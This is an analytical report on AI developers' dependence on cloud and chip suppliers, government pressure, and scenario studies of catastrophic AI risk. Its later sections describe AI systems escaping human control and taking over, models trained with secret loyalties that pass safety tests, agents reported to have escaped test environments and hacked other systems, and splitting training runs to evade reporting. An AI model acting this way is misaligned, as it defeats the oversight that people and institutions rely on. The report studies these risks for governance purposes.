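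Musk has discussed the possibility of cutting Anthropic off. 新智元's *我看错了Anthropic！骂了大半年，马斯克突然改口* (2026) recounts that in July an X user pointed out that he could seriously damage Anthropic whenever he liked. Musk promised never to do it, according to iMasters' *Elon Musk aluga servidores para a rival Anthropic* (2026). The rent Anthropic pays probably protects it better than his promise does. In January Musk had himself complained that Anthropic had stopped xAI's engineers from using Claude's newest coding features.

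If SpaceX gave notice as soon as it could, Anthropic would lose all these machines by the end of May 2027. Anthropic plans to replace short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity, but much of that capacity will come later. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) points out that $213.8 billion of the commitments are conditional or can be terminated, and that Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of this after September 2027. Some suppliers still need loans, buildings or permits. For example, $34.9 billion of an agreement with Lambda, a smaller cloud company, will lapse if Lambda cannot lease a site.

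Short-term computing is also expensive. Anthropic bought $5 billion of it in the third quarter and went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A $2 billion charge for matching donations also contributed to the loss.

### Suppliers that are also rivals and shareholders

Anthropic tells investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its suppliers and customers, but also its competitors and shareholders. Among the risks Anthropic describes, Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, highlights two. These companies could "prioritize their own compute needs" in a shortage. They could also learn how Anthropic's business works from its use of their machines, and use that knowledge to compete with it.

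Late delivery may be a more realistic danger than outright refusal. If Microsoft delivers chips late, Anthropic can cancel that part of the order and keep its money. But a developer that planned to train a model on those chips would still have to find others, probably at short-term prices. Such a delay could be unintentional. Microsoft said in October that some of the capacity it rents from other companies was running late.

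Amazon would badly hurt both Anthropic and itself if it stopped serving Anthropic. The immediate damage to Anthropic would be severe, because Amazon's Indiana campus held about 40% of Anthropic's computing power at the end of 2025. But Anthropic's minimum payments equal about 19% of the future sales Amazon's cloud business has under contract. Amazon also owns a share of Anthropic worth perhaps $135 billion to $160 billion, according to Fortune (2026). If a refusal reduced Anthropic's value by a fifth, Amazon would lose around $30 billion on its shares alone.

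Google might have more to gain from a refusal because its Gemini models compete directly with Claude. To profit, though, it would have to win enough new Gemini business to replace $16.5 billion a year in payments and cover the fall in the value of its Anthropic shares. Many of Claude's users would probably choose OpenAI rather than Gemini. A refusal by either hyperscaler would also frighten other developers that rent from it.

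Their shares give these companies little formal control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that its business partners mostly hold shares without votes. A trust with no financial interest in the company can elect most of the board, and the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on other matters. As a supplier, Amazon can pressure Anthropic, but it cannot simply vote to change how Anthropic uses its models.

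Anthropic has two main ways of reducing its dependence on its suppliers. It spent years developing software that assigns each task to a suitable chip, whether from Amazon, Google, Nvidia or AMD, so it can move some work when one supplier fails. It has also begun to lease chips in data centres that partners will run for it alone, under a programme called Anthropic Direct. The first leases will cost $125.2 billion over five years. Three of its suppliers, Broadcom, Google and Amazon, may provide up to $77 billion of financing between them.

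### How OpenAI and Microsoft loosened their tie

Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier until January 2025, when the two companies replaced exclusivity with a right of first refusal. OpenAI could then seek capacity elsewhere, but Microsoft could choose to provide it instead. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up that right too, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI has since also rented capacity from Oracle, Google and Amazon.

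Microsoft also found an alternative to OpenAI. It signed a contract with Anthropic in November 2025, a month after it gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, and began to offer Claude to its own customers. Microsoft and OpenAI can each withstand a dispute more easily now than in 2024, but they are still closely connected. Microsoft owns roughly a quarter of OpenAI and will receive much of OpenAI's spending for years.

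OpenAI escaped because the other clouds badly wanted its business. A small developer would find this much harder because it could not promise anyone $250 billion, and in a shortage the clouds might have no chips left to offer it.

### What the competition authorities found

By January 2024, three partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers were large enough to worry the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which ordered the companies to hand over information about their deals. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), came out a year later and examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google.

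The cloud companies' investments gave them shares in the developers or rights to part of the developers' revenue or profits. Some cloud companies also had the right to be consulted on important decisions, or terms that limited the developer's dealings with other clouds. The developers had to spend much of the money on the investor's cloud services. If a cloud company invests $4 billion and the developer must spend $3 billion of it on that company's services, the developer has only $1 billion to spend freely, while the cloud company gets $3 billion back as sales and keeps its shares.

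The partners also shared information. Depending on the deal, a cloud company could learn about a developer's models, finances or plans, and a developer could learn about future chips and help improve them. The FTC's staff warned that such partnerships could make it harder for developers to switch clouds and give the cloud companies sensitive information that competitors lacked. They also worried that other developers might struggle to get chips and engineers.

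The FTC could compel companies to answer, which gave the study an unusual strength. But FTC staff did not conclude that anyone had broken the law, and could not measure how often a cloud company had used its rights to change a developer's behaviour. Andrew Ferguson, who became FTC chairman three days after publication, dissented from part of the report.

The deals have also changed since the report appeared. Amazon had then invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which is now obliged to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon. That obligation now matters far more than the original investment. Exclusivity has become less important because both developers now use several clouds.

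European authorities have concentrated on ordinary business customers. An inquiry by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which ended in July 2025, found that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30 to 40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure, and that less than 1% of customers switched provider each year. The inquiry recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would allow the CMA to impose rules on their conduct, and suggested starting early in 2026.

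In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should count as "gatekeepers" under the EU's Digital Markets Act. Neither meets the act's usual numerical thresholds, so the Commission has to show that businesses depend on them, which it planned to do in about a year. In a third investigation, it is examining whether the act suits cloud services. Gatekeepers must follow rules on fair treatment and on moving data. These rules would help an insurer that wanted to change clouds much more than a developer that had promised one of those clouds $110 billion.

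### When a company refuses service

Microsoft's role in one recent refusal of service is disputed. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft says it never suspended services to the court itself and was in touch with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. It is unclear how far Microsoft made the decision alone, but the US sanctions had created the legal risk. In October the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with OpenDesk, an open-source German alternative.

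In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner 49% owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft responded within days by cutting Nayara's staff off from their email and Teams accounts. Nayara complained that neither American nor Indian law required this. It moved its email to an Indian provider, Rediff, and sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the service about two days later.

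The third case began in August 2025, when *The Guardian* and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had stored huge numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Some of Microsoft's employees were already protesting against its work for the Israeli military. After a review, Microsoft disabled some of the storage and AI services the unit used, because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. No government had ordered it to act. *The Guardian* reported that the unit had already moved the data out of Microsoft's European data centre and planned to use Amazon's cloud. Microsoft could not stop the surveillance by enforcing its terms if another company would store the recordings.

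AI developers can refuse customers too. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from places it does not serve, such as China. The rule applies wherever a subsidiary operates, so a Chinese-owned company in Singapore lost access. Anthropic cited the risk that Beijing could compel such companies to share data or help its military. An executive told the *Financial Times* that the rule would cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. The excluded companies could still use Chinese models, and Zhipu quickly offered to help users of Anthropic's Claude switch.

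In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from nearly everyone because it had found the model unusually good at hacking. It gave access only to selected organisations that would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) put the model about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but found its practical advantage in discovering them less clear. Everyone else had to wait until June for a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. An open-weight Chinese model could build similar attacks after about five months.

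For those few months, Anthropic, a private company, decided which organisations could use the best available tool to defend themselves. The restriction may well have been wise, since attackers had to wait too, but a bank that Anthropic left out had no obvious way to appeal.

Marciniak suggests that such decisions are most likely to become a form of private government when people need the service, cannot easily replace it, cannot see how the company decides, and have nobody to review the decision. Nayara's case met most of these conditions at first, but Nayara could go to court and got its service back within about a week. The Israeli unit could apparently replace Microsoft. Companies without access to Mythos Preview could do little but wait.

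These are prominent cases, so they are weak evidence of how often refusals happen. Companies suspend many accounts for fraud or abuse without news coverage, and a customer that gives in to a private threat has no reason to disclose that it did.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense is a customer that can retaliate. It had used Anthropic's Claude on classified networks under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use the model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions and argued that today's AI was not reliable enough to control weapons without a human.

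On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon had alternatives, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work. But the Pentagon could not replace Claude at once, and US forces continued to use it during the campaign against Iran.

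Hegseth also wrote that no company that did business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all supply the military, so Anthropic could have lost most of its computing power. The three companies interpreted the order more narrowly and said they would keep offering Claude to customers outside defence work. Their large investments in Anthropic gave them good reason to do so.

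Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in San Francisco soon blocked much of the government's action. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Anthropic still listed the Pentagon among its risk factors in October, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

The dispute is good evidence that a developer can refuse even the US government, at least for a time. Anthropic was able to do so because most of its revenue came from elsewhere and the courts gave it some protection. But the refusal did not deprive the Pentagon of capable AI for long. It would have had a much greater effect if OpenAI and Google had insisted on the same limits.

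### What governments can make platforms do

Governments have more reliable tools than a supply-chain label. In 2026, US controls on some of Anthropic's models cut off customers on several clouds at once. Rohozinski points out that the US CLOUD Act also lets the US government demand data that American companies hold abroad. A cloud company can challenge such an order in court, but it cannot move its headquarters and data centres out of the government's reach in the meantime.

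Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. If Anthropic earned revenue at its third-quarter rate for a full year, its maximum fine would be about $2 billion, roughly what it will soon pay SpaceX every 20 days. The power to restrict sales is probably the stronger threat, though using it would also deprive European companies of a model they use.

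The Commission may soon test these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that it plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps as early as December 2026. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

Washington has relied more on agreements. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls should follow by the end of January. Amazon and Microsoft, which run two of the largest clouds, are not among the six. A company that broke its promise would not automatically face a penalty, though it might worry about its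 government contracts and export licences.

Customers can also limit platforms' power by switching providers, but this usually takes longer. The International Criminal Court took months to choose a replacement for Microsoft's software. Many businesses can switch from Claude to another model much faster, particularly if their cloud offers several, although they still have to check that the new model does the work properly. The EU's Data Act should make changing clouds cheaper from January 2027, when it is due to end the fees providers charge customers who leave. It cannot remove the cost of retraining staff or rewriting software.

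### Clouds as inspectors for regulators

Governments could also use the clouds' position to supervise AI developers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies act as intermediaries, much as banks do when they check their customers' identities and report suspicious payments. The clouds would protect models from theft, keep records of who uses large amounts of computing power, verify what customers tell regulators, and in some cases cut off those who break the rules.

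Much of this would not require a cloud company to read its customers' data. It already knows how many chips each customer rents and for how long, because it has to send a bill. From this it can estimate the size of a training run:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

Suppose a customer rents 100,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and achieves 40% of that speed. It would perform 100 trillion trillion operations in about 29 days. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set that number as the threshold for reporting a model to the government. At $2 per chip per hour, the rental would cost about $140 million, so the cloud company would almost certainly notice it.

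The cloud company would also need to distinguish training from inference. Training keeps its chips steadily busy, whereas demand for inference rises and falls with the number of users. Heim and colleagues think that providers could often tell the two apart from technical data they already collect. But providers would need access to a developer's code and files to tell what data it had used or whether it had run a particular safety test. Special hardware might eventually let a developer prove such facts without revealing anything else, but this needs more research.

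A developer could try to hide a large run by splitting it among providers. If it used ten equally, each would see only a tenth of the operations, well below the threshold, and the providers or a regulator would have to combine their records to notice. The developer could also move to a country with weaker rules, so Heim and colleagues consider international cooperation essential. Many of the largest developers own their machines, so the proposal also covers computing that a company provides to itself. Otherwise, Google could avoid inspection by using its own data centres.

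The proposal has lost most of its legal basis in the United States. Heim and colleagues based their plan on Executive Order 14110, which called for cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained very capable models. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The November 2026 export rule revives a small part of the idea for a different purpose by requiring chip sellers to consider who will use a data centre.

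Clouds' financial interests would also make them awkward inspectors. Amazon would lose billions of dollars if it had to cut Anthropic off, so it might be slow to report a violation. Google might be too quick to report one, since Anthropic is a competitor. Either could learn more about a rival's training runs than it knows today. Banks that report suspicious payments rarely have such conflicts, because few own as much as a sixth of a customer or sell the same product. Regulators would therefore need the power to inspect the clouds' records directly.

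## Scenario exercises and analyses of catastrophic risk

Nobody has yet had a decisive lead in AI, so researchers cannot observe what a leader would do with one or how its rivals and suppliers would react. In August 2026, *Superpowers and AGI*, from the US think tank CNAS, noted that even the effect on competition between the United States and China had still received comparatively little rigorous attention. Researchers have mostly relied on games, written scenarios and forecasts. These are weaker evidence than a count of chips, but they cover the sudden, extreme events that matter most to catastrophic risk.

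### The Intelligence Rising games

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game in which teams race to build AI that would change the world as much as farming or the steam engine did. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe what three of them learned from running 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers about two years. A team takes up to two policy actions, such as a blockade or a recruitment drive, and divides its research capacity among AI projects. It can keep these choices secret. Each team also has a budget and scores for soft, hard and cyber power. A facilitator uses these, often with dice, to decide what happens. A team that builds the most advanced AI rolls dice to find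 out whether the AI is safe.

Most games had 8 to 12 players, from AI companies, think tanks, insurers, universities and training courses. Five larger games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. In at least ten games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance.

Compute was a major source of conflict in most games. In about a third of the more recent ones, it was the main reason for China's actions against Taiwan, and Chinese forces invaded to seize TSMC's factories. This set Western companies back considerably, and China sometimes gained if it could restart production. But losing chip supplies only slowed AI progress, and Taiwan rarely decided the outcome. Hacking often mattered more towards the end, because a team could steal in one turn what its rival had needed years of computing to produce.

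More than one team often reached the most advanced AI in the final turn, so many games ended without a sole winner. Players tended to reject the idea that one company could grow rich enough to control the future, though the facilitators think it plausible and point to the East India Company. In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. No team delayed its most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game.

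Some of these results come partly from the rules. The designers deliberately let companies race ahead of governments that failed to act early, which helps explain why governments usually struggled to keep up. The same three people helped design the game, judged the players' actions and drew the lessons, and they had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The games can show how a series of understandable decisions might lead to disaster, but not how likely that is.

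They also provide little evidence about whether chip makers and energy-rich hosts could restrain the leaders, because neither had a team. The designers tried adding other teams in early versions, but those without advanced AI research of their own, or authority over someone else's, had few useful moves and rarely changed the result. That is a discouraging sign for middle powers, but the game combined researchers, data and compute into a single research score. A Dutch team that could halt ASML's deliveries might have done better under more detailed rules.

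### RAND's eight futures

RAND, a US research organisation, has examined the effects of concentration more systematically. For *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 experts and wrote eight scenarios about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform any intellectual task humans can.

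| Result | Several developers reach AGI | One developer leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains power | Democracies share the benefits and deny rivals the chips | Washington directs development and decides who gets access |
| US adversaries gain power | China draws level in a second cold war | China uses AGI for surveillance and spreads its influence abroad |
| Both lose power | AGI becomes cheap, and companies, criminals and states all use it | AI systems escape human control and take over |
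| Development stops | An accident leads to a treaty, which both powers partly evade | China fears permanent decline and takes drastic action, perhaps over Taiwan |

The cost of building AGI largely determines whether only a few developers have it or it spreads widely. If AGI takes huge numbers of scarce chips, few can build it, and export controls may reduce the number further. If someone finds a much cheaper method, or new factories make the chips widely available, more developers can build it.

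The last scenario is awkward for supporters of export controls, because in it the same controls that secure an American lead in another scenario give China a reason to fight. Pavel and colleagues compare China's position with Japan's in 1941, when American economic pressure helped persuade Japan's leaders that war was better than decline. They point out that China, unlike Japan then, has nuclear weapons and depends heavily on world trade, which might restrain it.

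A government might start a war it expected to lose if waiting seemed even less promising. Suppose China's leaders thought they had a 10% chance of avoiding American domination if they waited and a 30% chance if they attacked. They might attack. But if a credible agreement to respect China's independence raised their chances if they waited to 60%, they would do better to wait. After years of watching runners-up attack, the facilitators of Intelligence Rising came to regard such agreements as critical, though they admit that a country with much better AI might not keep its promise.

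Pavel and colleagues chose their eight scenarios for impact rather than probability, so the scenarios may not be equally likely. Both columns contain disasters, and the scenarios don't show which column is more dangerous.

### A forecast for 2027

Chip factories and data centres take years to build, so if a decisive advance came in 2027, the actors would have to rely mostly on the chips, suppliers and sites they had already arranged.

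*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes such an advance in a detailed story with two endings. The race continues in one, and the leaders slow down in the other. The slower ending illustrates how quickly a government might concentrate computing power held by competing companies. The president uses emergency powers to transfer computing from trailing American companies to the leading developer, raising its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%.

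The AI Futures Project, which published the story, has since changed its forecasts several times. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change in August, but the forecasts moved sharply in November.

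Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean an AI that a company would rather have alone than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

They changed their minds mainly because of METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled, perhaps 80% of it thanks to AI. On a logarithmic scale, this means that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast:

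2^0.8 = 1.74

*AI 2027* had expected that much help from AI five months later. But the forecast now depends heavily on METR's very uncertain estimate for one company, and the original scenario was too fast in other ways. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had reached only about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. The forecasters may well be right that AI is speeding up its own development, but their dates could easily change again.

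### How a small group could seize power

Anyone who has tried to take over a country has needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom could refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection even in an established democracy. This possibility is the main reason to think concentration is the greater danger.

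They describe three ways it could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey one person. The head of an AI company could train systems with a secret loyalty, and those systems would pass safety tests, spread through the armed forces and act later. Or a few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack, persuade and design weapons until they were strong enough to take power. Segal likewise warns that a laboratory with superintelligence might be able to seize power.

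Cloud companies, chip suppliers and hosts could block some of the steps, but their power declines as the plot advances.

| Step | Cloud company | Chip supplier | Host country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain exclusive use of the best AI | Could refuse machines or report unusual use | Could delay expansion | Could inspect the site or refuse permits |
| Make the AI loyal to a few people | Probably would not notice | Would not notice | Probably would not notice |
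| Put it to work in the army, government or in secret | Could cut it off unless it ran elsewhere | Could do little about chips already delivered | Could cut the power if the machines were on its territory |
| Take power | Probably too late | Too late | Might have to use force |

A plot might use too little computing power for a cloud company to notice. A thousand copies of a model, at 40 H100-equivalents each, would need about 2% of the computing power OpenAI used at the end of 2025, and the plotters could hide that among ordinary work. A chip embargo would also act slowly. If a developer's stock of computing power normally grew 2.6-fold a year, six months without deliveries would leave it with 38% less than planned, but its existing chips would still run.

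Much also depends on who is plotting. The government could send police to a data centre to stop a company's chief executive. A president would be much harder to stop, because the American cloud companies and most of their machines are within the government's reach. Taiwan and the Netherlands could refuse further deliveries, but that would not disable an AI system already running in Virginia. Courts, legislators and officers who still command human soldiers would probably do more than suppliers to restrain a president.

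Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore concentrate on safeguards that work before anyone is able to seize power. They want developers to adopt and enforce rules against helping with a coup, check models for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several institutions so that no small group has sole access. They also want governments to set rules for their own use of AI, supervise the leading developers, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

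Buying AI systems from several suppliers gives an army only limited protection against secret loyalties. If the army divided its systems equally among five suppliers and one had built in a secret loyalty, a fifth of the systems would take part in a coup. Past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so a fifth could be enough if everyone else hesitated. The suppliers would also need to be independent, because five companies that adapted the same open-weight model could all inherit the same secret loyalty.

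No one has attempted such a coup, and today's armies still depend on people. Plotters would also run a serious risk of losing control of the country to the AI, because once they had removed the people who might disobey them, few would be left to stop the AI if it disobeyed. That risk could deter careful plotters, though perhaps not reckless ones.

### Racing and attacks on rivals

Sharing advanced AI more widely makes a coup harder but gives more developers a chance to make a fatal mistake. In Intelligence Rising, each team that deploys the most advanced AI makes a separate dice roll for safety, and one failure can ruin the ending for everyone. If each system had an 80% chance of being safe and the risks were independent, the chance that all were safe would be 64% with two systems and 41% with four. A single developer could avoid these extra risks and might take more time over safety, but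 it might also become careless without competitors to expose its mistakes.

Competition can make everyone less careful even when they understand the danger. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a series of games and finds that shared risks could create conditions for cooperation if players take them into account.

Suppose two countries each decide whether to race or pause. If both pause, each gains 12. If both race, each gains 10. If only one races, it gains 20 and the other gets nothing. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Now suppose each country that races also adds a 10% chance of a catastrophe that would cost both countries 90. One country's expected results become:

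| | Other country pauses | Other country races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 12 | −9 |
| It races | 11 | −8 |

Pausing is now the better choice for a country only if it trusts the other to pause too. Such trust was scarce in Intelligence Rising. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI together, and when players did agree, at least one important party usually cheated.

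If states can't trust each other to pause, they might threaten each other instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that any state close to AI dominance would have to expect sabotage by its rivals. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A rival would start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and could go on to bomb data centres. Because every state would know this, none would try for dominance. To make this deterrence more stable, the paper suggests that states agree on what would provoke an attack and build large data centres far from cities.

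In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND criticised the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. Under nuclear deterrence, a government threatens to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM it threatens to attack to prevent a rival's progress. A nuclear launch is hard to mistake for anything else, but a government could easily misjudge how close a rival was to dominance. It might attack too late, or attack a project that posed no such threat.

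An attack on data centres might also achieve little. If a developer that triples its compute every year lost a quarter of its machines, growth at that rate would restore the old total in about three months. The delay could be longer if the attacker also hit sites under construction. But copies of the model could survive elsewhere, and developers can increasingly train across several locations. The wartime strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf showed that cheap drones can cause months of disruption, but not that a limited attack could end a determined state's AI programme. To cause more than a short delay, an attacker would have to keep attacking, which is much closer to ordinary war.

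Taiwan would be a more tempting target for China than hundreds of American data centres. Without TSMC's chips, American developers would lose most of their future growth, while Huawei already has to manage without TSMC. But American developers could keep using their far larger stock of existing chips, much as the Western teams kept going in the games. So China could start a war that might involve nuclear powers and still be behind in AI.

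Sarah Kreps's paper in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues instead that faster development could bring clarity and make relations more stable. This is plausible if governments fear AGI mainly because they don't know what it can do. Faster development would be a poor bet if it turned out that the first country to build AGI could disarm the others.

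Divided control also makes it hard for anyone to halt AI development. TSMC could stop making new AI chips, but its customers would keep using the ones they have. Anthropic could stop training, but OpenAI and Google might not. A joint halt would need agreement between at least the US and Chinese governments, and probably inspections of large data centres in both countries. The small number of chip makers would help, because inspectors could start from sales records. In RAND's treaty scenario, however, patchy inspections leave each side suspecting the other, and both secretly continue development.

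### If institutions set the pace

Both the coup argument and the case for attacking a leader assume that a better model quickly gives its owner much more power. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan doubt this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to transform society, but think its effects will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast models improve. Their view builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that counts even electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

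Kapoor and colleagues published their position on the same day that the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains why it is difficult to find a middle ground with *AI 2027*, the project's scenario. The two groups disagree partly about what happens after an AI becomes an excellent researcher. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that superintelligence follows.

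If they are right, a would-be dictator has much more work to do. An army has to buy the robots, test them, train people to use them and rewrite its procedures before it can do without soldiers. That could take years, giving officers, courts and suppliers time to notice and object. A rival would also have less reason to bomb a data centre, because a developer with a three-month lead could not achieve domination in that time.

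Slow adoption protects less well against some other dangers. A hacker can attack a hospital's computers whether or not the hospital has reorganised itself. AI developers can also change how they work far faster than an army can, as Anthropic's recent acceleration suggests. A leader who controls an institution can force it to change faster than it normally would, although doing so would attract attention.

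Kapoor and colleagues want societies to become more resilient, which they consider the most neglected form of defence. Resilience would reduce the dangers of both concentrated and divided power. A country with secure software, working courts and armed forces that can operate without AI is harder to take over from within. It also has less to fear from a rival's temporary lead, and so less reason to strike first.

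### When one actor could do without the others

A single hegemon would have to win before anyone could stop it:

time needed to overpower the others < the shortest of (rivals' lag, time for a supplier's refusal to hurt, time for opponents to act)

Suppose a leader is three months ahead, a chip embargo would take six months to hurt it badly, and its opponents would need four months to agree on what to do. The leader has to finish within three months, before its rivals catch up. No state or company could do that with today's AI. If AI made research ten times faster for the leader alone, the leader could make thirty months of progress at the old pace in those three months. That might be enough if the new abilities included reliable ways to disable other countries' weapons and computers.

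The leader would also have to keep its discoveries to itself. In Intelligence Rising, theft repeatedly wiped out a lead at the last moment. Today, rivals can also learn from the outputs of any model a developer sells. A leader could prevent this by keeping its best model private, but it would give up revenue that helps pay for its chips. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance sees a central uncertainty for national strategies in whether one developer will gain a runaway lead or open models will keep the field competitive. If there is a runaway lead, the program thinks American technology could give Washington unprecedented insight into other countries and leverage over them.

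A state could shorten the time it needed by taking control of several layers at once. The US government already has some authority over the companies that own most AI compute, and a president might combine their machines, as in *AI 2027*. The companies could sue, but a court case might take longer than the lead lasted. An American company trying to dominate without the government's help would find this harder, because its data centres would be vulnerable to that government. China's Communist Party, Segal writes, clearly commands the country's technology companies, but it has far fewer chips to combine.

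Foreign suppliers would lose their veto if the leading country no longer needed them. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends making more AI chips in the United States as insurance against a war over Taiwan. These factories would also make it easier for the United States to ignore Taiwan's wishes. The United States would not be fully independent while it still needed Dutch lithography machines and Korean memory, but a large enough stock of chips could let it do without both for the few months that mattered.

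Other countries could make this outcome less likely by preparing a substitute. Stanford's program describes a "third stack", in which middle powers would combine open models with hardware from various suppliers and pool their buying power. They would have to agree on common standards, and Washington could try to break up the group by offering members separate deals. A third stack would protect its members against being cut off, but not against a state that could disable their data centres. To guard against such an attack, they would need strong cyber defences and, in the extreme case, a military deterrent that the leader's AI could not defeat.
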